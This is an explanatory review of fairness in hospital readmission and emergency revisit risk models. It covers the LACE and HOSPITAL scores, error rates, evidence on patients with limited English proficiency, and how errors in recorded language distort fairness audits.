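# Fairness and bias in hospital readmission and emergency revisit models: language and socioeconomic proxies

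## What do readmission and revisit models predict, and how do hospitals use them?

Hospital readmission models estimate how likely a patient is to need another hospital stay soon after going home. Hospitals calculate this risk from existing records at or near discharge and use it to decide who gets scarce follow-up care, such as nurse calls and early clinic appointments. Emergency revisit models do the same for patients treated and sent home by an emergency department. The fairness of these models is in question because hospital records reflect more than illness. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) point out in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* that hospital use also depends on insurance, access to care and willingness to seek it. A model fitted to past hospital use can therefore underestimate the risk of people who have had trouble getting care.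 Researchers have studied this problem mostly by race and income, and there is much less direct evidence on language.

The index visit is the hospital stay or emergency visit after which returns are counted. A readmission is a new inpatient stay within a set time of discharge, usually 30 days. An emergency revisit is a new emergency department visit within a set time after the department sends a patient home, often 72 hours, nine days or 30 days. Papers do not always separate the two outcomes. The readmissions in *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions Using Limited Structured Electronic Health Record* (Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues, 2026) are return visits to emergency departments. A readmission may also become the index admission for the next count, under the Medicare text that the software vendor MDinteractive reproduces in *2026 MIPS quality measure 479*.

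People with limited English proficiency (LEP) speak English less than very well. The health policy organisation KFF estimates that about 28.5 million people aged five and over in the United States had LEP in 2024 (*Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency*, 2026). In hospital studies, researchers usually infer LEP from a non-English preferred language in the record or from a request for an interpreter.

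### One patient, two scores

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman who speaks mainly Spanish arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The hospital admits her with heart failure and sends her home after five days. She made one other emergency visit in the previous six months, which did not lead to a hospital stay. Her chronic illnesses score 2 on the Charlson comorbidity index, a standard tally of serious conditions.

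Many hospitals would score her with the LACE index, which researchers in Ontario built to predict death or unplanned readmission within 30 days. LACE stands for length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidity and emergency visits. *The HOSPITAL score and LACE index as predictors of 30 day readmission* (Robinson and Hudali, 2017) lists the points as follows.

| LACE input | Points | This patient |
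|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | One point for each full day up to three; 4 points for a stay of 4–6 days, 5 for 7–13 days and 7 for two weeks or longer | 4 |
| Acute or emergency admission | 3 | 3 |
| Charlson index | 0: 0; 1: 1; 2: 2; 3: 3; 4 or more: 5 | 2 |
| Emergency visits in previous six months | 0: 0; 1: 1; 2: 2; 3: 3; 4 or more: 4 | 1 |
| Total | 0 to 19 | 10 |

A common threshold for high risk is 10, so she just qualifies. According to the review *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies*, a high score can lead to a clinic visit within seven days, home visits from a nurse, phone calls to check symptoms, and remote monitoring. Newer software can also show staff why it flagged a patient. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) describes a design in which a patient whose risk comes mainly from earlier admissions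 and a long list of drugs would get care management and a medication review. A high creatinine result, a sign of poor kidney function, would prompt a referral to a kidney specialist.

Suppose a nurse rings our patient on the third day, with an interpreter, and learns that she is taking both her old water tablets and the new ones. The nurse can correct that in a few minutes. If the patient had stayed at home during her earlier bad spell instead of going to the emergency department, her heart would be no healthier, but her score would be 9 and nobody would ring. The hospital would learn of the mix-up only if she came back. The hospital also has little time to act. Alkayali, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, found that 47% of 30-day readmissions to Mayo Clinic hospitals came within a week of discharge and 68%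 within two weeks.

The HOSPITAL score, the other widely studied instrument, uses seven inputs to predict a narrower outcome, potentially avoidable readmission. Donzé, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *International Validity of the “HOSPITAL” Score to Predict 30-day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions*, used an algorithm to exclude readmissions that doctors could foresee, such as those for chemotherapy or childbirth, and most of those involving a newly affected organ system.

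| HOSPITAL input | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin below 12 g/dL at discharge | 1 | 0 |
| Discharge from an oncology (cancer) service | 2 | 0 |
| Sodium below 135 mmol/L at discharge | 1 | 0 |
| Any coded procedure during the stay | 1 | 1 |
| Urgent or emergency admission | 1 | 1 |
| Hospital admissions in the previous year | 0–1: 0; 2–5: 2; more than 5: 5 | 0 |
| Stay of five days or more | 2 | 2 |
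| Total | 0 to 13 | 4 |

A HOSPITAL score of 7 or more means high risk, 5 or 6 intermediate, and 4 or fewer low. If our patient's blood results are normal and she had one coded procedure, she scores 4. That makes her low risk by HOSPITAL but high risk by LACE, so whether she gets a call may depend on which score her hospital uses. Neither score includes language, income or help at home.

Donzé and colleagues note that hospitals can compute their score before the patient leaves, whereas the Charlson index inside LACE relies on billing codes that are usually available only after discharge. El Morr, Ginsburg and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Performance of a Modified LACE Index (LACE-rt)*, report that a Toronto hospital had to modify LACE before its staff could use it in real time. Donzé and colleagues also warn against treating their score's inputs as causes. A low haemoglobin predicts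 a return, but a transfusion would not necessarily prevent one.

### Counting the errors in 1,000 patients

*Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients*, a study of 127,550 patients in Singapore, reports enough data to work out what a LACE threshold of 10 does in practice. The results below are scaled down to 1,000 patients.

| | Readmitted within 30 days | Not readmitted | Total |
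|---|---|---|---|
| LACE 10 or more (flagged) | 29 | 128 | 157 |
| LACE below 10 (not flagged) | 41 | 802 | 843 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The *threshold* is the lowest score at which the hospital flags a patient as high risk, here 10, and everything else in the table depends on it.

- The *false negative rate* is the share of patients who did return whom the model had not flagged: 41 of 70, or 59%.
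- The *false positive rate* is the share of patients who did not return whom the model had flagged: 128 of 930, or 14%.
- The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who did return: 29 of 157, or 18%.

A lower threshold would catch more of the 70, but it would also lead to more calls to people who would have been fine without one.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risk and the rate at which patients with that prediction return. A model that predicted 18% for the flagged group and 5% for everyone else would be well calibrated here, since 29 of the group's 157 patients and 41 of the other 843 came back. It would still have a high false negative rate, because 41 of the 70 patients who returned were not flagged.

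The *AUC*, also called the C statistic, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who returned above a random patient who did not; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 70 patients who returned and the 930 who did not make 65,100 possible pairs. If the yes-or-no flag were the only score, the patient who returned would rank higher in 23,258 pairs, lower in 5,248, and tie in 36,594. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.64. The full LACE score has 20 possible values, so it splits many of those ties. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many patients a particular hospital will miss.

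Alkayali and colleagues assume, for illustration, that follow-up lowers the risk of readmission by a fifth. On that assumption, calling the 157 flagged patients would prevent about six readmissions. Calling the 41 patients the model missed would prevent about eight more, but to reach them the hospital would have to call all 843 unflagged patients or find a better way to identify the ones at risk.

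Simple scores commonly have high false negative rates. Donzé and colleagues tested the HOSPITAL score on 117,065 discharges from nine hospitals in four countries. The score was very well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.72, and 22.8% of its high-risk group had a potentially avoidable readmission. But that group made up only 14% of discharges and, by the study's counts, accounted for about a third of the avoidable readmissions. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier cohort study by Damery and Combes in which only about a quarter of the patients who returned had a high LACE score.

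The same threshold can also perform quite differently from one hospital to another. Robinson and Hudali applied the LACE and HOSPITAL scores to 432 discharges from a general medical service in Springfield, Illinois. A LACE score of 10 or more flagged roughly nine in ten of the patients who returned and about four in five of those who did not. Every patient had been admitted as an emergency, which adds 3 points, and the average Charlson index was above 4, which adds 5, so many patients reached the threshold with a two-day stay. LACE had an AUC of 0.58 in this group, against 0.75 for HOSPITAL. Only 35 patients returned, so both figures are imprecise, but a hospital that adopts a published threshold without checking it locally could easily end up with a flag that barely distinguishes between its patients.

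### How accurate are current models?

Most current models use far more data than LACE and predict moderately better. The strongest 2026 readmission result comes from Alkayali and colleagues, who used 617,841 discharges from all 19 Mayo Clinic hospitals and 277 candidate predictors, including laboratory results, medications and social variables. Their model had an AUC of 0.796. Its average predicted risk was 16.5%, and patients returned within 30 days after 16.3% of discharges.

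The Mayo team also asked what would happen if a hospital could help only a fixed share of patients, which is closer to how follow-up programmes work than a threshold chosen for statistical reasons. The last column below is calculated from the team's figures.

| Share of discharges offered help | Positive predictive value | Share of all readmissions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by risk | 74% | about 77% |
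| Top 10% | 57% | about 65% |
| Top 20% | 43% | about 47% |

The highest rankings are well founded, but a hospital that can call only one patient in five will still miss nearly half of those who will return. Predictions of the week in which a patient would return were much weaker. Among patients still at home after a week, only 16% of those in the top 5% by predicted risk returned in the following seven days.

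Other results are lower. Several teams use MIMIC-IV, a public research database of one medical centre's records from 2008 to 2019. *An Integrated Framework* reports an AUC of 0.696 on it and cites a systematic review that gives 0.65 to 0.70 as the usual range. Najafi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV*, reached 0.743 by grouping diagnoses, drugs and tests into medically meaningful categories. Alkayali and colleagues rebuilt their own model on MIMIC-IV and got 0.781. These results are less comparable than they look, because the teams included different hospital stays, which changes the readmission rate. Najafi and colleagues counted 422,622 admissions with a readmission rate of 20.1%, while Alkayali and colleagues counted 267,491 discharges with a rate of 15.3%.

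*Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data*, a 2026 study of 62,085 admissions to one large hospital, also reported an AUC of 0.743, using plain logistic regression. At the study's chosen threshold, the false negative rate was 36% and the false positive rate was 21%. More complex methods alone do not seem to improve prediction much. Ghosh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which machine learning raised the AUC by an average of 0.03 over older approaches.

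A small study from Oman suggests why progress is slow. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* (Al Wahaibi, Al Jaadi and colleagues, 2026) used the same records of 881 patients to predict both deaths and returns to hospital or the emergency department. For death within 90 days, the best model available at admission had an AUC of 0.821. For returns, it was 0.645. The comparison is rough because there were only 42 deaths, but it makes sense. Death follows fairly closely from how ill someone is, which the chart describes well. Whether someone comes back also depends on who is at home, whether they understood the instructions and whether they could get an appointment, and the chart records little about any of these.

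### Emergency revisits

Models of emergency revisits have less data to use than readmission models, because an inpatient stay produces days of test results and nursing observations, while an emergency visit may produce only a handful of codes. The patients sent home are also a selected group. *Development and internal validation of a simple risk stratification score*, a 2026 study of returns within 24 hours, explains that doctors tend to admit people whose findings are clearly abnormal. Those who go home have fairly normal findings on record, and their first vital signs may do little to distinguish those who will return.

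Ghosh and colleagues tested four types of model, from decision trees to a small language model, on 50,000 emergency encounters from New York State in 2019. The records had an average of 4.2 diagnosis codes each and no vital signs, laboratory results or clinical notes. The models had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. Giving them every available code instead of the first few made almost no difference.

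The outcome is often rarer too, depending on how it is counted. In *Clinical and diagnostic factors associated with 72-h unscheduled return*, a 2026 study of a children's emergency service, 5.0% of 30,170 visits led to a return within 72 hours. Ghosh and colleagues counted returns within 30 days to any hospital in their data and found a rate of 21.1%, higher than the Mayo readmission rate. The count also depends on whether it includes returns to other hospitals. *Deep Learning for Emergency Department Sustainability* (Juang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites an American study in which 8.2% of patients returned within 72 hours, 32% of them to a different institution. A hospital that trains a model only on its own records would count those patients as not having returned.

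The rarity of revisits also makes AUC a poor guide to a model's usefulness. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Model for 30-Day Emergency Department Revisits* (Sun, 2026) studied 36,230 adults sent home from a South Korean hospital's emergency department, 2.2% of whom returned there. The best model had an AUC of 0.90 and flagged 94% of those who returned, but also 31% of those who did not. Among 1,000 such patients, about 22 would return, and the model would flag 21 of them along with about 300 others, so fewer than one in ten flagged patients would return. The AUC also deserves some caution, because the lowest and highest risk groups in Sun's summary together contain 838 revisits, but the study recorded only 798 in total.

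Richer records improve predictions. Juang and colleagues used records from 184,653 emergency visits to a hospital in Taiwan, including doctors' free-text notes, and reported an AUC of 0.853. The notes contributed more to the predictions than the vital signs and counts.

### Scoring patients and scoring hospitals

Since 2012, Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has cut payments to hospitals with more readmissions than expected. Ghosh and colleagues report that the cut can reach 3% of a hospital's base inpatient payments, and that in fiscal year 2023 cuts totalled $320 million across 2,273 hospitals, nearly three-quarters of those Medicare evaluated.

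Medicare uses its own models to estimate how many readmissions to expect. They are easily confused with LACE or HOSPITAL because they share the outcome and some of the inputs, but they score hospitals rather than individual patients. The broadest is the hybrid hospital-wide readmission measure, which belongs to a quality reporting programme separate from the penalties. It adjusts a hospital's readmission rate for how ill its patients were, so that a hospital does not look worse just because its patients were sicker.

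The measure is a hybrid because it combines insurance claims with data from hospitals' electronic records. The claims supply risk variables and determine which of five specialty groups each index admission belongs to: surgery and gynaecology, general medicine, cardiorespiratory, cardiovascular or neurology. The electronic records supply 13 more items, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, lists in *2028 Results Reporting Key Dates and Resources* as six vital signs and seven laboratory results. The federal eCQI Resource Center specifies the first values recorded for the stay, because the aim is to capture how ill the patient was on arrival, not how well the hospital then did. Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital IQR Program* (2026) summarises a rule change under which, for payments from fiscal year 2028, hospitals need to supply the clinical items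 for only 70% of discharges and may leave out up to two vital signs and two laboratory results.

The two kinds of score can also be unfair in different ways. If a patient score runs too low for some group, its members go without calls and appointments. If a hospital measure adjusts too little for the patients a hospital serves, the hospital looks worse than it should, and where money depends on the result, it has less to spend on everyone. The Medicare measure also comes too late to help patients who have just gone home. For discharges between July 2026 and June 2027, hospitals have until October 2027 to submit their data and will see their results in spring 2028.

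## Do patients with limited English proficiency return to hospital more often?

On average they do, but the difference is small and varies a lot between hospitals. Chu, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Association between language discordance and unplanned hospital readmissions or emergency department revisits*, reviewed 49 studies, most of them American, and pooled 18 that followed adults after a hospital stay. Patients who preferred a language other than the local one had 1.11 times the odds of readmission within about a month. Odds are the number of patients who return divided by the number who do not, so an odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, was 1.04 to 1.18. If 15% of English speakers return, an odds ratio of 1.11 means that about 16.4% of the other group do.

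An average this close to 1 can occur even when results differ widely between places. Only 11 of the 31 adult readmission studies in the review found a statistically significant link with language. Some of the others were too small to detect one, but the results of large studies also conflict, and a few found fewer returns among patients with LEP. Nearly all of this research is observational, so it can show which patients return but not how much the language barrier contributes.

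### Returns to the emergency department

In *The Association Between Limited English Proficiency and Unplanned Emergency Department Revisit*, Ngai, Grudzen and colleagues (2016) studied adults who came to the emergency department of Mount Sinai Hospital in New York in 2012. They counted patients as having limited English proficiency (LEP) if the record gave a preferred language other than English. The full sample had 2,943 patients with LEP and 38,829 English speakers, but the revisit analysis included only 2,282 and 30,575, mainly because they left out people with a recent hospital stay. Within 72 hours, 5.0% of patients with LEP returned, compared with 4.1% of English speakers. In total, 115 patients with LEP returned, about 21 more than if they had returned at the same rate as English speakers. The researchers also excluded anyone with more than four visits in the year, although those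 are the patients a revisit model is most likely to flag.

Larger studies have had mixed results. *Improving Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study of 64 New Jersey emergency departments in which patients with LEP again returned more often. But in 18 emergency departments of one health system in the upper Midwest, they did not. Results for children are also mixed. *Association of limited English proficiency and increased pediatric emergency department revisits* (2021) reports that children with LEP in Boston returned more often, while Greenky, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *A Reversed Trend*, found almost no difference in Atlanta.

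| Setting | Size | Return within | Adjusted odds ratio, LEP against English (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, adults | 32,857 patients | 72 hours | 1.24 (1.02–1.53) |
| New Jersey, 64 departments | 1.3 million patients | 72 hours | 1.12 |
| Upper Midwest, 18 departments, all ages | 745,464 visits | 72 hours | 0.99 (0.92–1.06) |
| | | 7 days | 0.99 (0.93–1.05) |
| Boston, children | 63,601 visits | 72 hours, then sent home | 1.15 (1.01–1.30) |
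| | | 72 hours, then admitted | 1.28 (1.03–1.58) |
| Atlanta, children | 152,945 patients | 7 days | 1.03 (0.98–1.09) |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the Midwest result. The study covered 27,906 visits by patients with LEP, and the upper limit of its 72-hour interval is 1.06, below the New Jersey estimate. But the patients were different. In New York, 82% of those with LEP were Hispanic. In the Midwest, Spanish speakers made fewer than half of the visits by patients with LEP, Somali speakers made 18% and Arabic speakers made 11%.

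Among the Midwest patients who returned within 72 hours, those with LEP had 1.19 times the odds of admission to hospital that English speakers had (1.01 to 1.40). They may have waited until they were sicker, or doctors may have admitted them as a precaution, which Ngai and colleagues say can happen when staff fear that a language barrier will complicate follow-up. A model trained on all revisits in these departments would show no effect of language, but one trained only on returns that end in admission would probably show one.

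The Atlanta result depends partly on who counted as having LEP. Greenky and colleagues counted children for whom the family or staff requested an interpreter. This put 2,520 children whose recorded language was English in the LEP group and left 3,216 children with another recorded language in the comparison group. Mixing the groups this way tends to shrink any difference between them. The Atlanta hospitals had also expanded from four Spanish interpreters in 2003 to 37, and Greenky and colleagues think better communication explains why their patients with LEP fared about as well as the rest. That may be true, but the earlier Atlanta study they compare their results with found a gap in admissions, which is not evidence that a gap in returns ever existed there.

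### Does the patient's condition matter?

Shail Rawal and colleagues at the University of Toronto compared 2,336 patients with LEP and 7,545 English-proficient patients after stays at two teaching hospitals. They separated two acute conditions, pneumonia and hip fracture, from two chronic ones, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). HealthDay (2019) reported the main results, and Chu and colleagues list the full set. The figures below are relative risks, which compare rates rather than odds.

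| Condition | Readmission within 30 days | Emergency visit within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1.29 (1.08–1.54) | 1.32 (1.12–1.55) |
| COPD | 1.51 (1.11–2.06) | 1.25 (0.95–1.66) |
| Pneumonia | 1.00 (0.77–1.31) | 1.11 (0.89–1.40) |
| Hip fracture | 1.05 (0.64–1.74) | 1.12 (0.76–1.66) |

Rawal and colleagues suggest that heart failure and COPD may be "communication-sensitive conditions". Much of the treatment for heart failure happens at home and depends on the patient understanding which drugs to take and which symptoms to report. The hypothetical Spanish-speaking patient with heart failure, for example, went home and took both her old and her new water tablets. *The Language of Health*, published by the Toronto hospitals' research arm, UHN Research, gives unadjusted figures: about 22% of heart failure patients with LEP returned to the emergency department within 30 days, compared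 with 15% of the others.

The contrast between acute and chronic illness is uncertain because the intervals overlap. The pneumonia data are compatible with an increase as large as the one for heart failure, and the hip fracture data are compatible with almost any effect. A later paper, *Associations Between Patients' Primary Spoken Language and Perioperative Outcomes After Hip Fracture*, supports the hip fracture result, reporting no notable link between language and either emergency visits within 30 days or readmission within 90 days.

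Studies of heart disease elsewhere match the Toronto pattern less closely. In a Bronx study that Chu and colleagues list, 29% of Spanish speakers with heart failure returned within 30 days, compared with 28% of English speakers, before any adjustment. By Rawal's explanation, language should matter less after a heart attack because it is an acute event. Spanish speakers in the Bronx did return less often after a heart attack, at 14% against about 20%. But in Victoria, Australia, patients with LEP had twice the odds of readmission after an emergency procedure to reopen a blocked heart artery (2.01, interval 1.21 to 3.36).

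Most studies of surgical patients find no link between limited English proficiency (LEP) and readmission, according to the review *Association of Language Barriers With Perioperative and Surgical Outcomes*. The exception it identifies is a study of gynaecological cancer surgery, which found an odds ratio of 3.36 but included only 58 patients with LEP and had a confidence interval of 1.01 to 11.15. Results for emergency visits after surgery vary even more. Of two Boston studies in Chu and colleagues' review, one found that patients with LEP had three times the odds of a visit within 30 days of bowel surgery, and the other found about two-thirds the odds within a year of weight-loss surgery.

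Results can differ even between studies of general medical patients in one city. In San Francisco, Karliner and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 1.3 for 30-day readmission in 2010, and 1.07 in the baseline period of a later study. *Racial Disparities in 7-Day Readmissions from an Adult Hospital Medicine Service* analysed 18,808 patients discharged between 2016 and 2019. Chu and colleagues record its odds ratio for LEP as 0.88, meaning fewer returns. The shorter time window may explain some of the difference, but a San Francisco hospital could have found support in these studies for a positive effect, a negative effect or none.

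### What happens when all non-English speakers are pooled?

Karliner and colleagues' 2010 study is one of the few to give separate results by language. As an illustration, the last column of the table applies the study's odds ratios to a patient whose risk would be 15% if she spoke English.

| Patient's language | Odds ratio for 30-day readmission (95% interval) | Implied risk |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 15% |
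| Any other language | 1.3 (1.0–1.7) | 19% |
| Chinese | 1.7 (1.2–2.3) | 23% |
| Spanish | 1.5 (1.0–2.3) | 21% |
| Russian | 0.8 (0.5–1.4) | 12% |

A model that recorded only "not English" would give all of these patients 19%. At a threshold of 20%, it would not flag the Chinese or Spanish speaker, although each would exceed it based on their own group's figures. The Russian speaker's score would be too high. The interval for Russian speakers is wide, so their true risk could well be above that of English speakers, but the difference between Russian and Chinese speakers is probably real.

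Pooling language groups can also hide a difference. A Sydney study of 115,666 emergency patients, also in Chu and colleagues' review, counted returns within 28 days. Its counts give return rates of 4.1% for English speakers, 4.1% for all patients from other language and cultural backgrounds combined, and 5.5% for Arabic speakers. These rates are unadjusted, so illness or age may explain the higher rate among Arabic speakers.

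*Language matters* (Dacier, Mejia and colleagues, 2026), the newest study to separate language groups, compared surgical patients with LEP at New Jersey hospitals classed as "language serving" with similar patients at other hospitals. The comparison has no English speakers, so it can't show whether patients with LEP return more often than English speakers do. Within seven days, 2.5% of patients returned after leaving language-serving hospitals and 5.0% after leaving the others. The odds ratios were 0.46 for Spanish speakers, 0.49 for speakers of other common languages and 0.50 for speakers of rare ones. Dacier and colleagues conclude that disparities are worse for the groups other than Spanish speakers, but the three ratios are nearly the same and their intervals overlap heavily. The stronger finding is that the hospital matters, whichever language the patient speaks.

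It is less clear which hospitals do better. *Association of the Nurse Work Environment and Disparities in 7-Day Readmissions* (Sliwinski, 2024) also used New Jersey records and found that patients with LEP were more likely to return if their hospital treated many such patients. The link was statistically significant only where nurses had poor working conditions. Hospitals that see many patients with LEP are evidently not always well equipped to care for them.

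Few researchers could analyze languages separately. Twersky, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Limited English Proficiency on Healthcare Access and Outcomes*, reviewed 137 American studies and found inconsistent definitions of limited English proficiency, small samples and a narrow range of languages and regions.

### Why do the results conflict?

Researchers adjust for different factors. In Boston, the link between LEP and children's revisits weakened once researchers adjusted for insurance. In New York, the odds ratio rose from 1.19 to 1.24 after they adjusted for insurance, illness and several other factors together. Language and insurance are often linked. In Atlanta, 86% of the children in the interpreter group had public insurance, compared with 61% of the rest. Adjusting for insurance shows whether patients with LEP return more often than English speakers with the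 same coverage, but any extra returns that insurance explains still affect the hospital and the families.

Similar results can also look different when only some are statistically significant. In *Effect of Language Barriers on Hospital Readmissions and Ed Revisitations*, Barwise, Kolar and colleagues matched 1,027 Mayo Clinic patients with LEP to 1,027 English speakers by age, sex, race and Charlson index. Within 30 days, 17.7% of the patients with LEP returned to hospital, compared with 14.3% of the English speakers. After further adjustment for length of stay and discharge destination, the odds ratio was 1.25 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.58). This difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is larger than the pooled one and only slightly below the unadjusted ratio of about 1.29. Barwise and colleagues say the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

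Access to interpreters probably explains some of the variation, though the evidence is thin. Chu and colleagues found an odds ratio for readmission of 0.90 (0.77 to 1.05) in studies that confirmed patients had access to interpreters, compared with 1.14 (1.06 to 1.22) in studies that did not specify access. But the first figure is based on four estimates from two studies, which may differ from the rest in other ways. Many hospitals provide little interpreting. At Mount Sinai, staff documented a professional interpreter at 527 of 4,225 visits by patients with LEP, about one in eight.

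Returns to other hospitals could matter as much as any of this. Ngai and colleagues had no record of patients who went to a different emergency department, and they did not know whether patients with LEP did so more or less often than others. In the American study cited earlier, 32% of 72-hour returns were to a different institution. Suppose that 5% of each group return, but 32% of the returning English speakers go elsewhere, compared with 15% of the returning patients with LEP. The first hospital would record returns by 3.4% of English speakers and 4.3% of patients with LEP, an odds ratio of about 1.26. That is as large as the New York result, even though both groups returned equally often. If patients with LEP were more likely to go elsewhere, the same error would hide a real excess.

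### What does this mean for a model?

A simple model that includes language gives it one coefficient, so it multiplies the odds of return by the same amount for every patient with LEP. The Toronto results suggest this is too crude even within one hospital, because an average across all conditions would be too low for heart failure and too high for pneumonia. The average would also depend on the mix of patients. A model trained at a hospital that treats many people with heart failure could have a larger coefficient than one trained at a neighbouring hospital that treats few, even if language had the same effect on each condition at both.

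The coefficient for LEP also depends on the other variables in the model. If a developer adds insurance, the estimated effect of language may shrink, as it did in Boston, because insurance accounts for part of the difference. A hospital therefore cannot safely add a published odds ratio for LEP to its own score. The New York odds ratio would raise the predicted odds of a revisit by about a quarter, which would be wrong in the Midwest.

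Estimating the effect locally is safer but often impractical. If about 15% of English speakers return, a study would need about 11,000 patients with LEP and as many English speakers to have an 80% chance of detecting the pooled odds ratio of 1.11. Barwise and colleagues had 1,027 patients with LEP from three years of discharges. At that rate, the hospital would need more than 30 years of records to reach 11,000, and even more to estimate the effect for each language.

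## How does a patient's language reach a model, and how well is it recorded?

A prediction model can use the preferred language field, which most studies also use to identify patients with limited English proficiency (LEP). It can also infer a patient's language indirectly from interpreter requests, ethnicity, address, or notes staff wrote after talking with the patient. All of these sources are somewhat unreliable, and their errors affect both the model and any later check of its fairness.

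### The preferred language field

A registration clerk usually fills in the preferred language field, and the simplest way to check it is to ask patients again. In 2017, a research assistant asked patients on the internal medicine wards of two academic hospitals in Toronto. Of 323 patients, 96 preferred to discuss their care in a language other than English, and the field correctly recorded this for 60 of them, a sensitivity of 63%. It was also correct for 225 of the 227 patients who preferred English, a specificity of 99%.

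The audit's percentages imply that one of the two hospitals had identified 57 of 70 patients and the other only 3 of 26. At both, the software entered English unless a clerk changed it. But the first hospital trained its clerks to ask every patient about language, while clerks at the second had no training and usually asked only patients who seemed to have trouble speaking English.

A later Toronto audit also included 323 patients, but it is a separate study of different hospitals. In *Accuracy of preferred language data in a multi-hospital electronic health record*, Ford, Bodley and colleagues (2025) report interviews at three community hospitals in the summer of 2024 with patients, or with their decision-makers when patients could not answer. The record identified 86 of the 124 patients (69%) who preferred a language other than English, and it was wrong for 7 of the 199 who preferred English.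 These hospitals already require staff to ask about language at registration, so a requirement alone does not guarantee accurate language data.

The record seemed more likely to miss men, younger patients and patients on internal medicine wards, though the data are also compatible with no difference. Ford and colleagues suggest that relatives may speak for some patients at registration, and that kidney patients have more contact with the hospital and so more chances to correct the entry. They found no clear difference between languages, but with 26 languages among 124 patients, they had little chance of detecting one.

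They also cite better results from American outpatient care, including 94% accuracy at a large organisation in California. Overall accuracy can be misleading. If 5% of a clinic's patients prefer a language other than English and the clinic records everyone as an English speaker, its language field is 95% accurate but identifies none of those patients. The Toronto community hospitals recorded language correctly for 86% of all patients but missed nearly a third of those who preferred a language other than English.

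These errors affect care as well as statistics. Suppose the Spanish-speaking patient with heart failure arrives with a daughter who speaks fluent English, and the clerk leaves the language field set to English. The patient's LACE score stays the same, but the nurse who phones on the third day has no reason to book an interpreter and may never learn about the two kinds of water tablet.

Even a correct entry records which language a patient prefers, not how well they speak English. Some people who prefer Cantonese for medical conversations speak English very well. Others may say they prefer English when they would understand more in another language. *Disparities in Rates of Inpatient Mortality and Adverse Events* notes that nearly 43% of California residents reported speaking a language other than English, but only about 17% of hospital records there listed another language as the patient's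 main one for health care. Much of that difference must come from bilingual people who are happy to use English, and hospital patients may also differ from the general population. But the study raises the possibility that some patients say "English" because they fear discrimination.

### What wrong entries do to an audit

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its model has a higher false negative rate for patients who prefer a language other than English. The true rates are 50% for these patients and 30% for patients who prefer English, a gap of 20 percentage points, and both groups return equally often. The hospital has to sort patients by its language field, which has the same error rates as the combined 2017 Toronto sample.

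Of the 261 patients recorded as English speakers, 36 prefer another language. The false negative rate for this group is (225 × 30% + 36 × 50%) ÷ 261, or 32.8%. The 62 patients recorded as preferring another language include two who prefer English, so their rate is (60 × 50% + 2 × 30%) ÷ 62, or 49.4%. The gap measured in the audit is therefore about 17 points, while the true gap is 20.

The same calculation works for any hospital. If *p* is the share of patients recorded as preferring another language who really do, and *q* is the share of recorded English speakers who really prefer English, then:

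measured gap = true gap × (*p* + *q* − 1)

The table applies this to the Toronto counts. The counts for the separate academic hospitals are worked back from the published percentages.

| Hospitals | Correct among those recorded as preferring another language | Correct among those recorded as English speakers | Measured gap when the true gap is 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both academic hospitals, 2017 | 60 of 62 | 225 of 261 | 16.6 |
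| Academic hospital where clerks asked everyone | 57 of 57 | 93 of 106 | 17.5 |
| Academic hospital where clerks asked only some patients | 3 of 5 | 132 of 155 | 9.0 |
| Three community hospitals, 2024 | 86 of 93 | 192 of 230 | 15.2 |

The community hospitals identified a larger share of their patients who preferred another language than the academic hospitals did, yet an audit of their records would understate the gap by more. More of their patients preferred another language, so the ones they missed made up more of the "English" group. They also wrongly recorded seven English speakers as preferring another language. At the academic hospital where clerks asked only some patients, an audit would be expected to show less than half the true gap, but in practice it couldn't measure the gap because the record listed only five patients as preferring another language. At a return rate of 15%, fewer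 than one of them would be expected to come back.

Ford and colleagues conclude that research based on such records may underestimate differences between language groups. That follows if the patients missed by the record are like the ones it identifies, as the calculation above assumes, but they may differ. At a hospital where clerks ask only patients who struggle with English, the missed patients probably speak it better than those who were asked. If the model's false negative rate for the 36 missed patients were 35%, the true gap between all patients who prefer another language and all who prefer English would be about 14 points, and the audit would overstate it at 19. However, the patients whom nobody asked may also be the ones who never got an interpreter. If the false negative rate for them were 70%, the true gap would be about 28 points and the audit would show only 14.

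A hospital can check the accuracy of its own language field with fairly little work. One investigator did all the interviews for the 2024 audit in about a month. With *p* and *q* from a similar sample, the hospital could correct a measured gap by dividing it by (*p* + *q* − 1), provided it also had some idea of which patients the record was missing.

### Patients with no recorded language

The 2017 audit found no blank language entries because the software filled in English by default, so a field can look complete even when a patient's language was never recorded. Other records show when the language is missing, and at least one hospital system has found that the patients with missing entries are unusually ill.

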